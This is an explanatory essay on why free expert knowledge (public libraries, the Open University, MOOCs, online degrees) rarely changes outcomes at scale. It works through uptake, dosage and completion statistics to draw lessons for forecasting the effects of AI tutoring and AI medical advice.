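# Why Free Expert Knowledge Rarely Changed Behavior, and What That Predicts for AI

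## The steps between free knowledge and a changed outcome

The access-uptake gap is the difference between how many people could use a free source of knowledge and how many use it enough to benefit. It appears wherever institutions have offered the public expertise at little or no cost, including through public libraries, open universities, free online courses and health websites. Researchers in different fields identified it separately and gave it different names. *MOOCs and the Funnel of Participation* (Clow, 2013) describes a funnel that narrows steeply from the people who have heard of an open learning site to the few who make progress on it. *The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) describes much the same pattern among users of online health programs.

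The gap is more interesting because people mostly expected large changes. In 1924 Sidney Pressey, a professor at Ohio State University, invented a teaching machine the size of a portable typewriter, on which students answered questions by pressing one of four keys. He promised faster learning, but the machine was a commercial flop, according to Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem*. Massive open online courses (MOOCs), which anyone can join for free, followed nearly ninety years later. Clow quotes one writer who thought MOOCs could bring major shifts in educational practice and another who called them the buzzword of 2012.

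Eysenbach attributes part of the surprise to the researchers themselves. They tend not to expect users to reject an application, especially one they helped build, so they pay little attention to those who leave. He notes that Everett Rogers's 550-page book on how new ideas spread has about five pages on people who adopt something new and then drop it.

AI chatbots are the latest source of nearly free expertise, and using one takes less effort than finishing a course. It is not yet clear whether the lower effort will get more people to start, keep going and act, or whether forecasts for AI tutoring and AI medical advice account for the people who won't.

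### The chain and the formula

Suppose a health service puts a free course about high blood pressure on its website. Everyone with an internet connection now has access. Some of them open the course, and the share who do is the uptake. Some of those complete enough lessons to benefit. Researchers call this the dose, meaning how much a person uses something compared with the amount thought necessary for a benefit. The learner then has to understand the lessons correctly and act on them by taking the pills every day or cutting down on salt, which doctors call adherence. The outcome, blood pressure, can change only after all these steps.

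*Using the causal chain to make sense of the numbers*, from 3ie, a nonprofit that helps evaluate development projects, sets out nearly the same sequence for those projects. It starts with 100 people in the target population and counts how many know about the project, turn up, understand, agree, do what it recommends and finally benefit. Grand claims for a project tend to depend on all 100 benefiting. 3ie's example is the social fund, a scheme that pays for local projects which communities choose at a meeting. Far more people had heard of the fund in Malawi than in Zambia, yet the same low percentage in both countries had taken an active part in the meeting. The evaluators found no effect on social capital, the outcome the scheme's backers had hoped for, which is unsurprising given how few people took part.

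A short formula turns the chain into a number:

*effect of the offer = uptake × share of users who reach a useful dose × effect on those who reach it*

The effect of the offer is the average effect on everyone who had access, whether or not they used it. To see how the formula behaves, take some invented numbers. A school district offers 1,000 pupils a free mathematics program. Forty percent of them start it, which makes 400. A quarter of the starters persist, which leaves 100. Those 100 gain 0.30 standard deviations (SD), the unit in which researchers report learning gains. A gain of that size moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. So:

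0.40 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.03 SD

That is enough to move the average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The same program, with the same pupils, can yield three quite different headlines:

| Average over | Pupils | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone offered the program | 1,000 | 0.03 SD |
| Everyone who started | 400 | 0.075 SD |
| Everyone who persisted | 100 | 0.30 SD |

The 0.03 SD gain in the example is an average over 900 pupils who gain nothing and 100 who gain 0.30 SD. Because the factors multiply, a better program does little for the average while few pupils stick with it. Raising the gain from 0.30 to 0.40 SD lifts the average only to 0.04. Getting half the starters to persist, instead of a quarter, lifts it to 0.06, if the extra persisters gain as much as the original ones.

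The last factor, the average gain among persisters, combines understanding and action. If only 40 of the 100 persisters acted on what they learned, and the other 60 gained nothing, an average gain of 0.30 SD means that those who acted gained an average of 0.75 SD. The distinction hardly matters for a mathematics test, which mostly measures what the pupil understood, but it matters a great deal for medical advice, where forecasters do better to use separate factors for understanding and adherence.

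Real figures can be more lopsided than the invented ones. Researchers at Khan Academy, a free website for practicing mathematics, studied pupils in 99 school districts and reported a gain of 0.26 SD for those who used the program as recommended, at least 30 minutes a week. According to Education Next, 4.7% of the pupils used it that much. If the others gained nothing, the average gain across all pupils was about 0.012 SD.

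Average effects that small are hard to detect even when they are real. The World Bank's *Statistical Power and the Funnel of Attribution* explains that when people drop out at each step, a study may detect changes in the early steps and still miss a change at the end. The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 100 times as many people as detecting one of 0.30 SD. A trial can therefore find no statistically significant effect even when the tool helped the people who used it.

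### The effect of the offer and the effect on users

The effect on users is the average effect on people who used a tool because they were offered it. It can differ greatly from the effect of the offer, as a cancer screening trial shows. In *Instrumental variables methods reconcile intention-to-screen effects across pragmatic cancer screening trials*, Angrist and Hull (2023) reanalyzed NordICC, a trial of about 85,000 people in Poland, Norway and Sweden. The trial's researchers invited a random third of them to have a free colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera, and only 42% of the people invited had one.

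After about ten years, 1.10% of the people without an invitation had developed colorectal cancer. The rate among the invited was 0.19 percentage points lower, and this is the effect of the offer. It includes the 58% who never had the examination, for whom the invitation presumably did nothing. So the effect of the offer is an average of real effects and zeros:

*effect of the offer = extra uptake the offer caused × effect on users*

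Dividing the 0.19-point effect of being invited by 0.42, the share of people examined, gives an effect of about 0.44 percentage points for those examined, using unrounded figures. Doctors had to invite roughly 530 people to prevent one cancer, but examine only about 230.

Dividing by attendance also explained why a British trial of sigmoidoscopy, which examines only part of the bowel, seemed to prevent more cancer than the colonoscopy trial, NordICC. Cancer fell by 0.37 percentage points among the people invited in Britain, nearly twice as much as in NordICC, but 71% of them attended. When Angrist and Hull adjusted for attendance, the effect on people who were screened was 0.52 points in Britain and 0.44 in NordICC, a difference well within the margin of error.

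Evaluators of social programs have made this correction for decades, and Bloom's (1984) *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* is the classic treatment. It is valid only if the offer is made at random, discourages nobody from using the tool, and affects the outcome only through use. The last condition means that people who ignore the offer gain nothing from it, which the US Department of Labor (2017) considers often a fair assumption. The uptake figure must also count only the extra uptake the offer caused. If a tenth of the comparison group found the same tool on their own, ten percentage points must be subtracted from the uptake rate in the group that got the offer.

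Which of the two effects to use depends on who is asking. A patient deciding whether to have the examination needs the effect on users. A health ministry estimating how many cancers a letter to every household will prevent needs the effect of the offer, as does anyone forecasting how a free tool will affect a whole population.

### Why users look better than the tool made them

Without a lottery, comparing people who used a tool with people who did not gives a biased estimate of its effect, because users differ from non-users beforehand. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, measured this bias. They offered health screenings, classes and cash rewards to 3,300 randomly chosen employees of the University of Illinois and kept another 1,534 out of the program. A little over half of the employees with the offer completed the screening and a questionnaire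 about their habits.

The randomized comparison put the program's effect on medical spending at an extra $52 a month, with a margin of error that easily included zero. An employer who compared participants with those who declined the offer would conclude that the program worked, because participants spent about $104 a month less, even after the researchers adjusted for many other differences. But in the year before the program began, participants' medical bills were already $1,384 lower on average, and they had been more likely to take part in local running events.

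The same difficulty applies to the Khan Academy figure, because nobody assigned the 4.7% to their half hour a week. Education Next quotes a fourth-grade teacher in Oakland who ran her own study and observed that motivated students are more likely to choose to use Khan. Those students might have done as well with paper and pencil. In MOOCs, too, nearly every activity predicts every other, a pattern that the education researcher Justin Reich called Reich's Law in Education Week (2015). Students who watch more videos also post more and score higher, so an observer can't tell from these correlations what effect the videos had.

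Selection usually makes a tool look more effective than it is, but it can also make it look less effective. When Angrist and Hull compared everyone in NordICC who had a colonoscopy with everyone who did not, the apparent benefit was 0.21 points, less than half of the 0.44 they estimated using the randomized invitations. These estimates are noisy, but taken at face value, they imply that people who accepted the invitation were already at higher risk than those who didn't, so the direct comparison understated the benefit of the examination.

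### Completion rates and their denominators

A completion rate is the share of a group who finish, and it means little unless the group is named. According to Clow, about 390,000 people visited iSpot, a website where beginners learn to identify wildlife. Of these, 21,000 registered and 9,000 contributed something. An advocate could therefore accurately report that 43% of registered users contributed, and a critic that 2.3% of visitors did.

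Arguments about free courses are usually about what students intended. Reich (2014) surveyed students in nine free Harvard courses and found that 5.0% of everyone who registered earned a certificate, compared with 19.5% of those who had said they meant to earn one. The narrower group is a fairer test of a course, but it is also more motivated than it seems because it includes only people who answered the survey. Among all respondents, whatever their intentions, 13.3% earned a certificate.

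Choosing the wrong denominator causes the largest errors when someone applies a rate from one setting to another. MoodGYM is a free website that offers help with depression in five modules. Eysenbach reports that 41 of 182 trial participants (22.5%) completed all five, compared with 97 of 19,607 casual visitors to the open site (0.5%). He attributes much of the difference to "push" from the trial itself, such as research assistants contacting participants. Using the trial's rate in the formula to predict the open site's results would give an estimate about 45 times too high.

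### Where the simple product misleads

The formula holds if each share is a share of the people who cleared the previous step and everyone who fell short gained nothing. Often, though, those who fell short gained a little. Suppose the 300 pupils who started the mathematics program and gave up each gained 0.05 SD. The average gain over all 1,000 pupils would then be 0.045 SD instead of 0.03, or 50% higher. These small gains also distort the result when the formula is used in reverse to estimate the effect on pupils who persisted. Dividing 0.045 by the 10% who persisted gives 0.45 SD, but the actual effect on them is 0.30 SD.

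It is harder to use the formula to predict what would happen if more people persisted, because the newcomers might gain more or less than the people already there. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs on health*, which covers the Illinois trial and a second one at a retail chain, suggests that the employees who stood to benefit most, such as those with poor health habits, were less likely to join. If so, the effect on users understates what the programs could do for everyone else. In schools, the newcomers may gain less. More minutes a week would not have done much for a seventh-grader described in Education Next, who clicked each possible answer in turn because she did not understand the question.

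### The case for small averages

A small average gain from free knowledge can still be worthwhile if it is real, because each extra user costs very little and small gains add up over a large population. A billion people gaining 0.03 SD on average learn as much in total as 100 million gaining 0.30 SD. EDUCAUSE Review's *Retention and Intention in Massive Open Online Courses in Depth* argues similarly that an instructor who graduates 5% of a class of 100,000 has reached more people than they could in a lifetime of ordinary classroom teaching. But selection alone could produce a measured gain of 0.03 SD, so such totals are easily wrong. Even a correct total would not support a forecast that the typical pupil or patient will be much better off.

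The other defense is that people who stop early may already have what they came for. Daphne Koller, a co-founder of Coursera, and her co-authors argued in EDUCAUSE Review's *Retention and Intention in Massive Open Online Courses* that retention makes sense only in light of what each learner intended. For many MOOCs, signing up was the only way to see the course. Someone who opens a statistics course to learn what a confidence interval is, and leaves after the second video, has lost nothing, and it is silly to count that person as a dropout.

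Reich's survey partly supports this. Only 56% of the students who answered it planned to earn a certificate, and some who had planned only to browse earned one anyway. But roughly four in five of those who intended to earn one did not. It is unknown whether they left satisfied, bored, defeated or busy. Harvard tried to ask students at the end of the courses, but most of those who replied had stayed.

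## Public libraries: who used them and what they changed

Public libraries lent books for free long before teaching machines existed, so they provide the longest record of what people do with free knowledge. Most American adults did not use them, and those who did mostly borrowed novels. Still, economists have found that children who grew up in towns with a new library stayed in school slightly longer, and that those towns produced more patents.

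### Who used them, and how often

In late 1947 interviewers from the University of Michigan asked a national random sample of 1,151 American adults when they had last used a public library. Ten percent had done so in the past month and another 8% in the past year. Forty-four percent had not been for over a year, and 37% had never been. Children used libraries far more. Almost half went at least once a year, and about a third went every month.

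Counts of library cards overstated how many people used libraries. About 25% of adults had registered with a library, but punch-card loan records from Montclair, New Jersey, show that fewer than half of the registered adults there borrowed a book in 1945. Under 5% of the town's adults took out about three-quarters of the books borrowed, and roughly 2% took out half. In several surveys from the period, 10 to 15% of adults with only a grade-school education used a library, and college-educated adults were about four times as likely to use one.

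Later surveys found more users, though the questions differ. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, reported by infoDOCKET, 51% of women, 38% of men and 58% of college graduates had used a library recently. In the same survey, 76% of adults agreed that libraries serve people's learning needs, so many adults approved of libraries but had not used one recently. Use is lower in England, where 66% of adults had not used a library in the past year, according to *Rediscovering libraries* (2025) from DCMS, the government department responsible for libraries there. According to DCMS's *Annual report to Parliament on public libraries activities*, about a quarter of adults had visited a library in person in mid-2025, and 16% had used library services online.

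The latest American figures come from *Public Libraries Survey Fiscal Year 2024 Data File Documentation and User's Guide* (Pelczar, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its averages per library multiply out to about 870 million visits a year among 335 million people, or 2.6 visits each. About 155 million people had registered, but as in Montclair, that number does not show how many of them came. Visits have fallen by more than 40% from 1.53 billion in 2011, according to the *Public Libraries Survey*, which is run by a federal agency, the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS).

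Some of that use has moved online. In IMLS's *Public Library Trends Between FY 2018 and FY 2023* (2026), electronic loans per person at the median library rose from 0.49 to 0.90 in five years. The pandemic also cut visits sharply, and they were still recovering in 2023.

Borrowing per user changed little over a much longer period. *Book Circulation Per U.S. Public Library User Since 1856* estimates from uneven records that users borrowed about 15 books a year from 1856 to 1978. Schooling spread and travel became cheaper over those 120 years, but neither seems to have made the typical user read more. After 1978 the figure fell by about half, partly because users borrowed films and recordings instead.

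### Leisure and learning

The philanthropists who paid for early libraries hoped people would use them to improve themselves. The political scientist Edward Banfield pointed out in a review of *The Public Library in the 1980's* that when popular demand for books came, it was for westerns, detective stories, best-sellers and hobby books.

Lending records from the 1940s support his claim. Fiction made up 60 to 65% of adult loans, while natural science accounted for about 2% and applied science for 4%. In Montclair, the heaviest borrowers, who took out more than 70 books a year, chose fiction three-quarters of the time, compared with about two-fifths for people who borrowed fewer than ten. Readers finished most of the novels they borrowed but left half to two-thirds of the nonfiction books unfinished, though some had probably found what they needed.

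A count of loans is therefore a poor measure of how much people learned. Roughly a third of adult loans were nonfiction, and these went disproportionately to occasional borrowers. The current American survey doesn't separate fiction from nonfiction, so nobody can use it to update the comparison. It does show that children's materials make up at least 44% of physical loans, and that children under 12 account for more than half of the attendance at library events. Novels give children reading practice, so the distinction between leisure and learning matters less for them.

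### What changed where libraries opened

Andrew Carnegie started work at 13 as a bobbin boy in a cotton mill, earning $1.20 a week. A neighbor let local working boys use his private library, and Carnegie later credited it with much of his success. His account is weak evidence of the library's effect, because we have no autobiographies from boys who read the same books and stayed in the mill. But the experience led him to pay for 1,618 public libraries in the United States between 1890 and 1921, and economists have used those grants to measure how libraries affected towns.

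Comparing towns with and without a Carnegie library would not show what the libraries changed, because towns had to apply for them. Officials wrote to Carnegie's secretary, offered a plot of land and promised to spend at least 10% of the grant every year on upkeep. A town that did all this probably already cared more about education than one that didn't.

Karger (2021), in *Essays on the Measurement of Income in Economic Analysis*, avoided much of this problem by comparing siblings. He linked children in the censuses of 1900 to 1930 to their records as adults in 1940. When a library opened, an 18-year-old had already grown up without it, while a six-year-old sibling would have it for most of childhood. Because the siblings had the same parents and lived in the same town, the comparison removes differences between families and lasting differences between towns.

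Access to a Carnegie library in childhood added 0.10 years of schooling on average, the equivalent of one child in ten staying in school for an extra year. It made no difference to wages, but it raised non-wage income by 4%, because the children were more likely to become farm owners, clerks or technicians and less likely to do manual labor, mining or factory work. The income result is less certain than the schooling result because the 1940 census recorded only whether someone had at least $50 of non-wage income, so Karger used 1950 data to estimate the amounts.

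He also checked whether something other than the libraries could explain the result. When he pretended that each grant had come 20 years earlier or later, the effect vanished. The opening of college libraries, which children probably couldn't use, had no effect on schooling either. Public high schools were spreading at the same time, but accounting for them did not change the estimate. A town may still have improved something else in the same few years, such as its elementary schools, and younger siblings may have benefited from that. Many people also can't be traced across censuses, and they may differ from those who can.

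*Knowledge Access* (Berkes and Nencka, 2020) compares patenting in cities that built Carnegie libraries with patenting in cities that qualified for a grant and applied but never built one. An earlier version, *'Novel' Ideas* (2019), describes the second group as cities that had preliminary approval and then turned the offer down. Both groups wanted a library enough to apply, so the comparison removes much of the difference in ambition. In the 20 years after construction, patenting rose by 7 to 11% in the cities that built a library.

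The weakness of this comparison is that towns may have refused libraries for reasons that also lowered their patenting. A council that did not want to pay for a library's upkeep may have been short of money, or unwilling to spend on anything else that helps inventors. Some of the extra patents may also have come from inventors who moved to the towns with libraries, in which case the country gained less than those towns did.

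Gilpin, Karger and Nencka (2024), in *The Returns to Public Library Investment*, studied what happens after present-day libraries spend heavily on their buildings and equipment. Visits, children's loans and children's attendance at events rose by an average of 5 to 15%. Where spending reached $200 or more per student, reading scores in nearby school districts rose by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations. Places that invested and places that did not were on similar paths before the investment, which makes it less likely that the investing places were improving anyway.

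The gain in reading scores seems a little large, however. Suppose the investment raises the share of a district's children who use the library from 50% to 55%. If only the new users gained, they would have to gain 0.4 SD on average to raise the district average by 0.02 SD, which is more than Khan Academy's researchers reported for pupils who used the program as recommended. Either children who already used the library also read more, which is plausible, or something else in the community improved at the same time. A town that has agreed to renovate its library may also be spending more on other things.

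Librarians often said that libraries would make people better citizens, but in the 1940s the people who knew least about politics were the least likely to use them. Karger cites Michael Kevane and William Sundstrom, who found that the spread of libraries in the early 1900s had no effect on how counties voted.

### How a few users can move an average

Libraries that few people used could still have lasting effects, partly because some outcomes depend on very few people. Suppose a town of 10,000 produces three patents a year, or 60 over two decades. A rise of 7 to 11% would add four to seven. One or two people who regularly read the technical books could account for all of the additional patents, even if most residents never visited the library.

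These visitors need not be the library's heaviest users. In Montclair the heaviest borrowers mostly read novels, and reference department users in the 1940s were largely students, professionals and the better educated. So the small group that produces a library's long-run effects may hardly show up in its loan statistics. Usage data are good at showing that a tool will not change the typical person, but much worse at showing whether it will change a few people a lot.

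Children account for more of the schooling effect. They used libraries at more than twice the rate of adults, and a small gain at their age could lead to another, since a child who reads well enough to pass one grade may go on to the next. School also gives children a place to use what they have read. Gilpin and colleagues found larger effects in districts that spent more on their schools, which suggests that libraries and schools work better together.

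Karger estimates the effect of offering children a library, whether or not they used it. If a third of children were regular users, as in the 1940s, and nobody else benefited, the effect on users would be about 0.30 years of schooling. That is a large effect for free books, but it may be an overestimate, because children who never visited may have benefited from books that a friend or older sister brought home.

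Karger observed people 10 to 40 years after the census in which he first found them as children. A study of the same towns a year after their libraries opened would have found a modest number of borrowers and many novels, but it would have missed the extra schooling, most of which was still to come.

### From scarce books to abundant ones

A new source of knowledge is worth only as much as it adds to what people already had. Carnegie gave few grants in densely populated New England because it already had hundreds of public libraries. Many went to the Midwest. The estimates of Karger and of Berkes and Nencka therefore mostly describe places where a library was a big change. A child in such a town might otherwise have had only a handful of books at home.

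Few places are like that now. By 2013, 96% of Americans lived in an area with a public library, according to IMLS, and most of them could also read on a phone. Patents have become easier to search too. Before the internet, an inventor had to go to a special patent library or to the patent office's headquarters in the Washington area, but now anyone can search them at home. Another free source mostly competes with other free sources for the same person's time, so there is good reason to expect it to have less effect than the first library in a farming town.

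Gilpin and colleagues' results come from this later period and seem to suggest that libraries can still help. But they measured how improving existing libraries affected test scores, so their estimate can't be compared with Karger's to show how much of the old effect remains.

The case for a smaller effect is also incomplete, because individual help is still scarce even though text is now abundant. A pupil stuck on an algebra problem can find hundreds of explanations online and still have nobody to point out which step went wrong. If a free tool can do that, its effect on the pupil may be closer to that of a town's first library than to that of a tenth website. How much closer depends on what help the pupil would otherwise have had, which varies a lot between a school with good tutors and a school with none.

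The 0.10 years and the 7 to 11% are averages that already include people who ignored the library. A forecaster who does start from the Carnegie results should therefore not reduce them just because most people won't use a new tool. That would make the forecast too low, unless there is reason to think that fewer people will use the tool than used the libraries.

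## Open universities and free online courses: who enrolled and who finished

Unlike a library loan, a course ends in a pass or a fail, and institutions record who enrolls, so researchers can count how many students didn't finish. Nearly everyone who enrolled in free online courses didn't finish them. When courses cost money and counted toward a degree, most students finished each course, but many still left without the degree.

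### The Open University

The Open University has taught students across the UK at a distance since 1971. It provides human tutors, awards full degrees, and has no entry requirements for most courses. According to the Open University, a third of its students in 2024-25 had arrived with one A-level or less, too little to get into most other British universities, and 67% worked while they studied. A year at full-time pace costs about £6,900, which students can borrow.

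About 59% of the students who enrolled at the Open University in 1971 eventually graduated, compared with 22% of those who entered in the 1990s. Alan Woodley and Ormond Simpson reported both figures in a chapter on dropout in *Online Distance Education* (edited by Zawacki-Richter and Anderson, 2014). At British universities generally, 82% of full-time students and 39% of part-time students graduated. Many distance universities in other countries had graduation rates of around 10% or less.

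The 22% figure probably understates how well the Open University did. HEFCE's *Part-time first degree study* (2009), a report from the body that then funded English universities, followed people who began studying part-time in 1996-97. Among those who took on at least 30% of a full-time load, 24% of the Open University's entrants had a degree after 11 years, compared with 48% at other universities. But until 2003-04 the Open University recorded every student as signing up for single modules, the courses that add up to a degree. HEFCE therefore had to include students who wanted only one module, while at other universities it counted only students aiming for a degree.

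By 2006-07 the records separated students who wanted a degree from those who wanted only module credits, and about half of the Open University's new students wanted only credits. If the same was true ten years earlier and none of those students graduated, the graduation rate among students who wanted a degree would have been about 48%, the same as at other universities.

Newer figures suggest that this accounts for only part of the gap. The Open University's *Access and Participation Plan* for 2025 to 2029 reports completion rates for first-degree students who started between 2012 and 2015. Among White students, 35.0% completed, compared with 71.7% of White part-time students at other universities. Among Black students, the rates were 31.2% and 64.9%. Poverty doesn't explain the difference either. Open University students from the least deprived fifth of neighborhoods had a completion rate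 of 41.3%, lower than the 66.6% for students from the most deprived fifth at other universities.

Prior schooling and pace of study are more likely explanations. The university can predict a new student's chance of passing quite accurately from previous education, age and a few other facts, and it admits people whom other universities would turn away. HEFCE also found that, at every kind of university, students who took on very little work in their first year were much less likely to graduate. Light loads may themselves reduce the chance of graduating, because they stretch a degree over many years, leaving more time for a new job or a baby to interrupt it. They are also a sign that a student has little time to study.

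Losses on each module add up over a degree. On average, 68.6% of the Open University's undergraduates pass a given module. If a degree took six modules and every student had that same chance of passing each one, about 10% would graduate. The real rate is more than three times as high because the students most likely to fail tend to leave early, and those who remain pass more often. According to Woodley and Simpson, up to 40% of students left in the first few weeks of their first module, and few of them ever came back.

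Times Higher Education obtained figures for everyone who began a module in 2013-14, including those who did not want a degree. Some 21% had completed their course, 7% were still studying, 22% had formally withdrawn and 51% had "lapsed", meaning they had left without telling anyone. Simpson and a colleague counted 14 ways a student could drop out of the university, such as missing a payment or not turning up to a summer school.

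Times Higher Education reported a completion rate of 37% for first-degree students in the most recent year, below the 40% that England's regulator, the Office for Students, expects of part-time degree courses. The regulator had lowered that threshold from 55%. Its *How student outcomes have changed since 2010* (2025) reports that 90.3% of young full-time students who started in 2019-20 completed, and that the rate for mature full-time students was 11.3 points lower.

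These rates slightly overstate completion everywhere, because the regulator counts students who are still studying at the cutoff as having completed. The Office for Students' *Student outcomes data* sets that cutoff for part-time students at six years and 15 days after they start. It suits the Open University less well than other universities, since Open University students can usually pause whenever they like, and Simpson says a degree there can take ten years. The measure is also always out of date. Wonkhe (2025) pointed out that the completion figures released in 2025 described students who had started between 2016 and 2019.

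### Free courses from Harvard and MIT

MOOCs dropped fees and most tutors as well as entry requirements. In 2012 their advocates expected them to bring university teaching to people who had no access to it. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) checked this against the records of every MOOC that Harvard and MIT had taught up to May 2018 on edX, the platform they founded. The records cover 261 courses, most of which ran more than once, and 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people.

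On average, 52% of the people who registered for a course never opened it. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente call the rest participants. In 2017-18, 30,650 of 980,589 participants passed, a completion rate of 3.13%. Of all registrations, fewer than two in every hundred led to a pass. The rate among participants had been 4.96% in 2013-14, so five years of work on the courses had not improved it.

Learners also spent little time in the courses. They spent a little over 48 million hours in total, or just under four hours per registration. Excluding people who never opened the course, the average was about eight hours, though the courses usually ran for weeks or months.

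Most people did not return the year after they first registered, which makes low completion a bigger problem than if they had come back each year to learn a little more. Of those who first registered in 2012-13, 38% registered for something the following year. That share fell with each new group, to 10% of the 531,213 people who first registered in 2016-17. The number of newcomers peaked at 1.1 million in 2015-16 and then halved.

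Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente also write that nearly all the growth came from the world's most affluent countries, but their own counts show a smaller share. Countries in the top category of the UN's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards, supplied 62% of the growth in registrations between 2012-13 and 2015-16. Countries in the lowest category made up 3.6% of registrations in 2012-13 and 3.2% in 2017-18, but their share of certificates fell from 4.6% to 1.4% as the platforms came to rely on selling certificates. In 2017-18, learners in these countries earned 298 certificates from about 55,000 registrations.

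### What the students meant to do

Koller and her colleagues at Coursera had some evidence for their objection that completion rates ignore what learners intended. In the course Writing in the Sciences, 24% of the students who said in a survey that they intended to earn a certificate did so, compared with 2% of everyone else. Koller's group proposed that a MOOC has two kinds of students, those who leave at a steady high rate and those who leave at a steady low rate, and that a survey might distinguish them.

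In Reich's Harvard survey, students who planned to finish a course were 4.5 times as likely to earn a certificate as those who planned to browse, after he allowed for age, education and other differences. Neither group left at a steady rate. About 18% of the browsers and 9% of the intending finishers left in the first 2% of a course's running time. Both groups then left slowly through the middle of the course and faster toward the end. Half of the intending finishers had gone by the time a course was 35% over. Intending to finish seems to slow the losses without changing when they happen.

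In the Harvard and MIT records for 2017-18, 15.42% of participants who said they intended to complete a course did so, compared with about 3% of all participants. The 3% figure is therefore misleading for people who were trying to finish, but about 85% of them still didn't. The completion rate for everyone who hoped to finish is probably below 15%, since the 15.42% includes only people who answered a survey.

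Paying is better evidence of intent than ticking a box. Learners could pay for a "verified" track, which gave them a certificate with their identity confirmed if they passed. In 2017-18, 46.02% of those who paid completed the course. Since more than half did not, browsers cannot be the whole reason for low completion. Some payers will have fallen ill or changed jobs, and some may have learned what they needed and stopped, although that is less likely for people who paid to earn a certificate.

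In the 2017-18 records, there were 9,329 completions among about 934,000 participants who did not pay, a rate of 1.0%. Payers made up less than 5% of participants but about 70% of completions. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente do not make this comparison; we calculated it by subtracting the payers from the total.

### An attempt to make students persist

If people who want to finish still drop out, a small push at the right moment might keep them going. Earlier studies had found that it did. One method was a survey before the course that asked students to write down when and how they would fit in the work. It cost almost nothing and had raised completion by as much as 29% in a few courses.

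Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling up behavioral science interventions in online education*, tried this and several similar methods in 247 courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford over two and a half years. The courses had 269,169 students, according to the review *Digital Choice Architecture in Medical Education*. The researchers expected medium to large effects, as before. Reich said the team had expected to finish in six to nine months (Young, 2020, *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result*).

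Students who made plans were more active, but only for the first week or two, and they were no more likely to finish. Across the whole trial, the average benefit of the methods could be as little as a tenth of what the earlier studies had found. A tenth of the earlier 29% improvement is about 3%. In a group where 15% would have finished anyway, a 3% relative improvement means fewer than one extra student in 200 finishes.

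Reflecting on how a course connected with their own values made students in developing countries more likely to finish, but only in courses where such students were otherwise falling behind. This would help universities if they could tell in advance which courses those were, but the researchers tried to predict this with machine learning and mostly failed.

The earlier results may have shrunk because small studies with striking results are more likely to attract attention than small studies that find nothing, so first estimates are often too high. Kizilcec and Reich put more weight on context, since a method can work for the students in one course and do nothing for those in another. In both cases, forecasters should expect a gain found in a handful of courses to shrink a great deal when the method is offered everywhere.

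Asanov, Asanov and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with over 45,000 Ecuadorian high school students and note, in *System-, teacher-, and student-level interventions for improving participation in online learning*, that teachers and schools also influence how much a pupil studies online. MOOCs lack this advantage, because nobody contacts an adult who stops watching.

### A cheap degree at Georgia Tech

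In 2014 the Georgia Institute of Technology began teaching a master's degree in computer science much like a MOOC, but for credit. *Meet Me in the Middle* (Joyner, 2022) followed the 23,835 students who had joined by summer 2021. Each class cost $540 and the whole degree cost $6,900 to $8,400, compared with $21,000 to $40,000 on campus. The online program accepts about three-quarters of applicants, while the campus program accepts about 15%, but online students still need a bachelor's degree and some background in computer science.

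By 2021, 68% of the students had graduated or were still enrolled. That figure includes people who had just started. Among students who joined before summer 2019, 37% to 45% of each entering class had dropped out. Most dropouts left early, and 45% of dropouts never earned a B or better in any course. Of the students who had passed two courses with at least a B, 84.5% had graduated or were still enrolled.

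The pass rate for a single class is easier to compare with a MOOC's completion rate. Students earned a C or better in 71% of enrollments and a D or better in 76%. The table lists these figures with the other rates for finishing one course.

| Course | Needed to enroll | Cost to the student | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT MOOCs, 2017-18, participants who did not pay | Nothing | Free | 1.0% |
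| The same MOOCs, participants who said they intended to finish | Nothing | Free, or a certificate fee | 15.4% |
| The same MOOCs, participants who paid | Nothing | Certificate fee | 46.0% |
| Open University modules, 2018-2023 | Usually nothing | Tuition | 71.5% |
| Georgia Tech online master's classes, 2014-2021 | Bachelor's degree | $540 a class | 71–76% |

The completion rates in the two bottom rows are surprisingly close. About seven in ten students finish a course at both the Open University, which admits people who left school with almost no qualifications, and Georgia Tech, which requires a first degree. The courses differ in level and the universities count completion differently, so the match may be partly luck. Still, the figures show that students without qualifications can finish a course about as often as graduates do.

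### Payment, credentials and people

The simplest explanation for the rising numbers in the table is that people who already intend to work hard are more willing to pay. The Harvard and MIT records support this. Between 2013-14 and 2017-18, the share of participants who paid rose from 0.6% to 4.7%. If paying made people finish, the overall completion rate should have risen too, but it fell from 4.96% to 3.13%. Over the same period, completion among those who did not pay fell from 4.7% to 1.0%, as we would expect if many of the keenest free learners had started to pay. This evidence is only suggestive, because other things also changed, including the courses on offer.

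Woodley thought that paying could also change behavior. In the early 1980s, he and a colleague were studying why more and more Open University students were dropping out of advanced modules when the university raised its fees and the trend reversed. He believed that higher fees made students try harder. But they may also have put off the people least likely to finish, which would raise the completion rate while reducing the number of students who learned anything. The two effects can't be distinguished from the completion rate alone, and a university could improve its apparent performance by raising fees.

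Credentials are another likely motive. A MOOC certificate is worth little to most employers, whereas an Open University module counts toward a degree. Joyner suggests that degree credit is one reason his students finish so much more often, along with tuition and an application process that deters less committed applicants. He can't separate their effects because everyone in the program faced all three.

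Students seeking the same credential aren't all equally likely to stay in their classes, however. In 2020-21 Georgia Tech taught 35 courses both online and on campus in the same semester. On average 14.4% of the online students withdrew, compared with 5.7% on campus, and the gap was as wide when the same professor taught both. Joyner points out that online students often have jobs and families, but also that they lose less by withdrawing. Online classes are offered several times a year and cost less to repeat, so a student facing a bad grade can drop the class and try again a few months later, while on campus the wait is usually a year.

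Flexibility lets people enroll who could not otherwise study, but it also makes leaving easier. Georgia Tech requires students who skip two semesters in a row to apply again. Joyner found that only 7% of those who could have taken such a break did so and then returned. The Open University usually lets students stop and restart at will, and more of its students leave than Georgia Tech's. The two schools also differ in admissions, so it is impossible to say how much of this gap comes from the rule.

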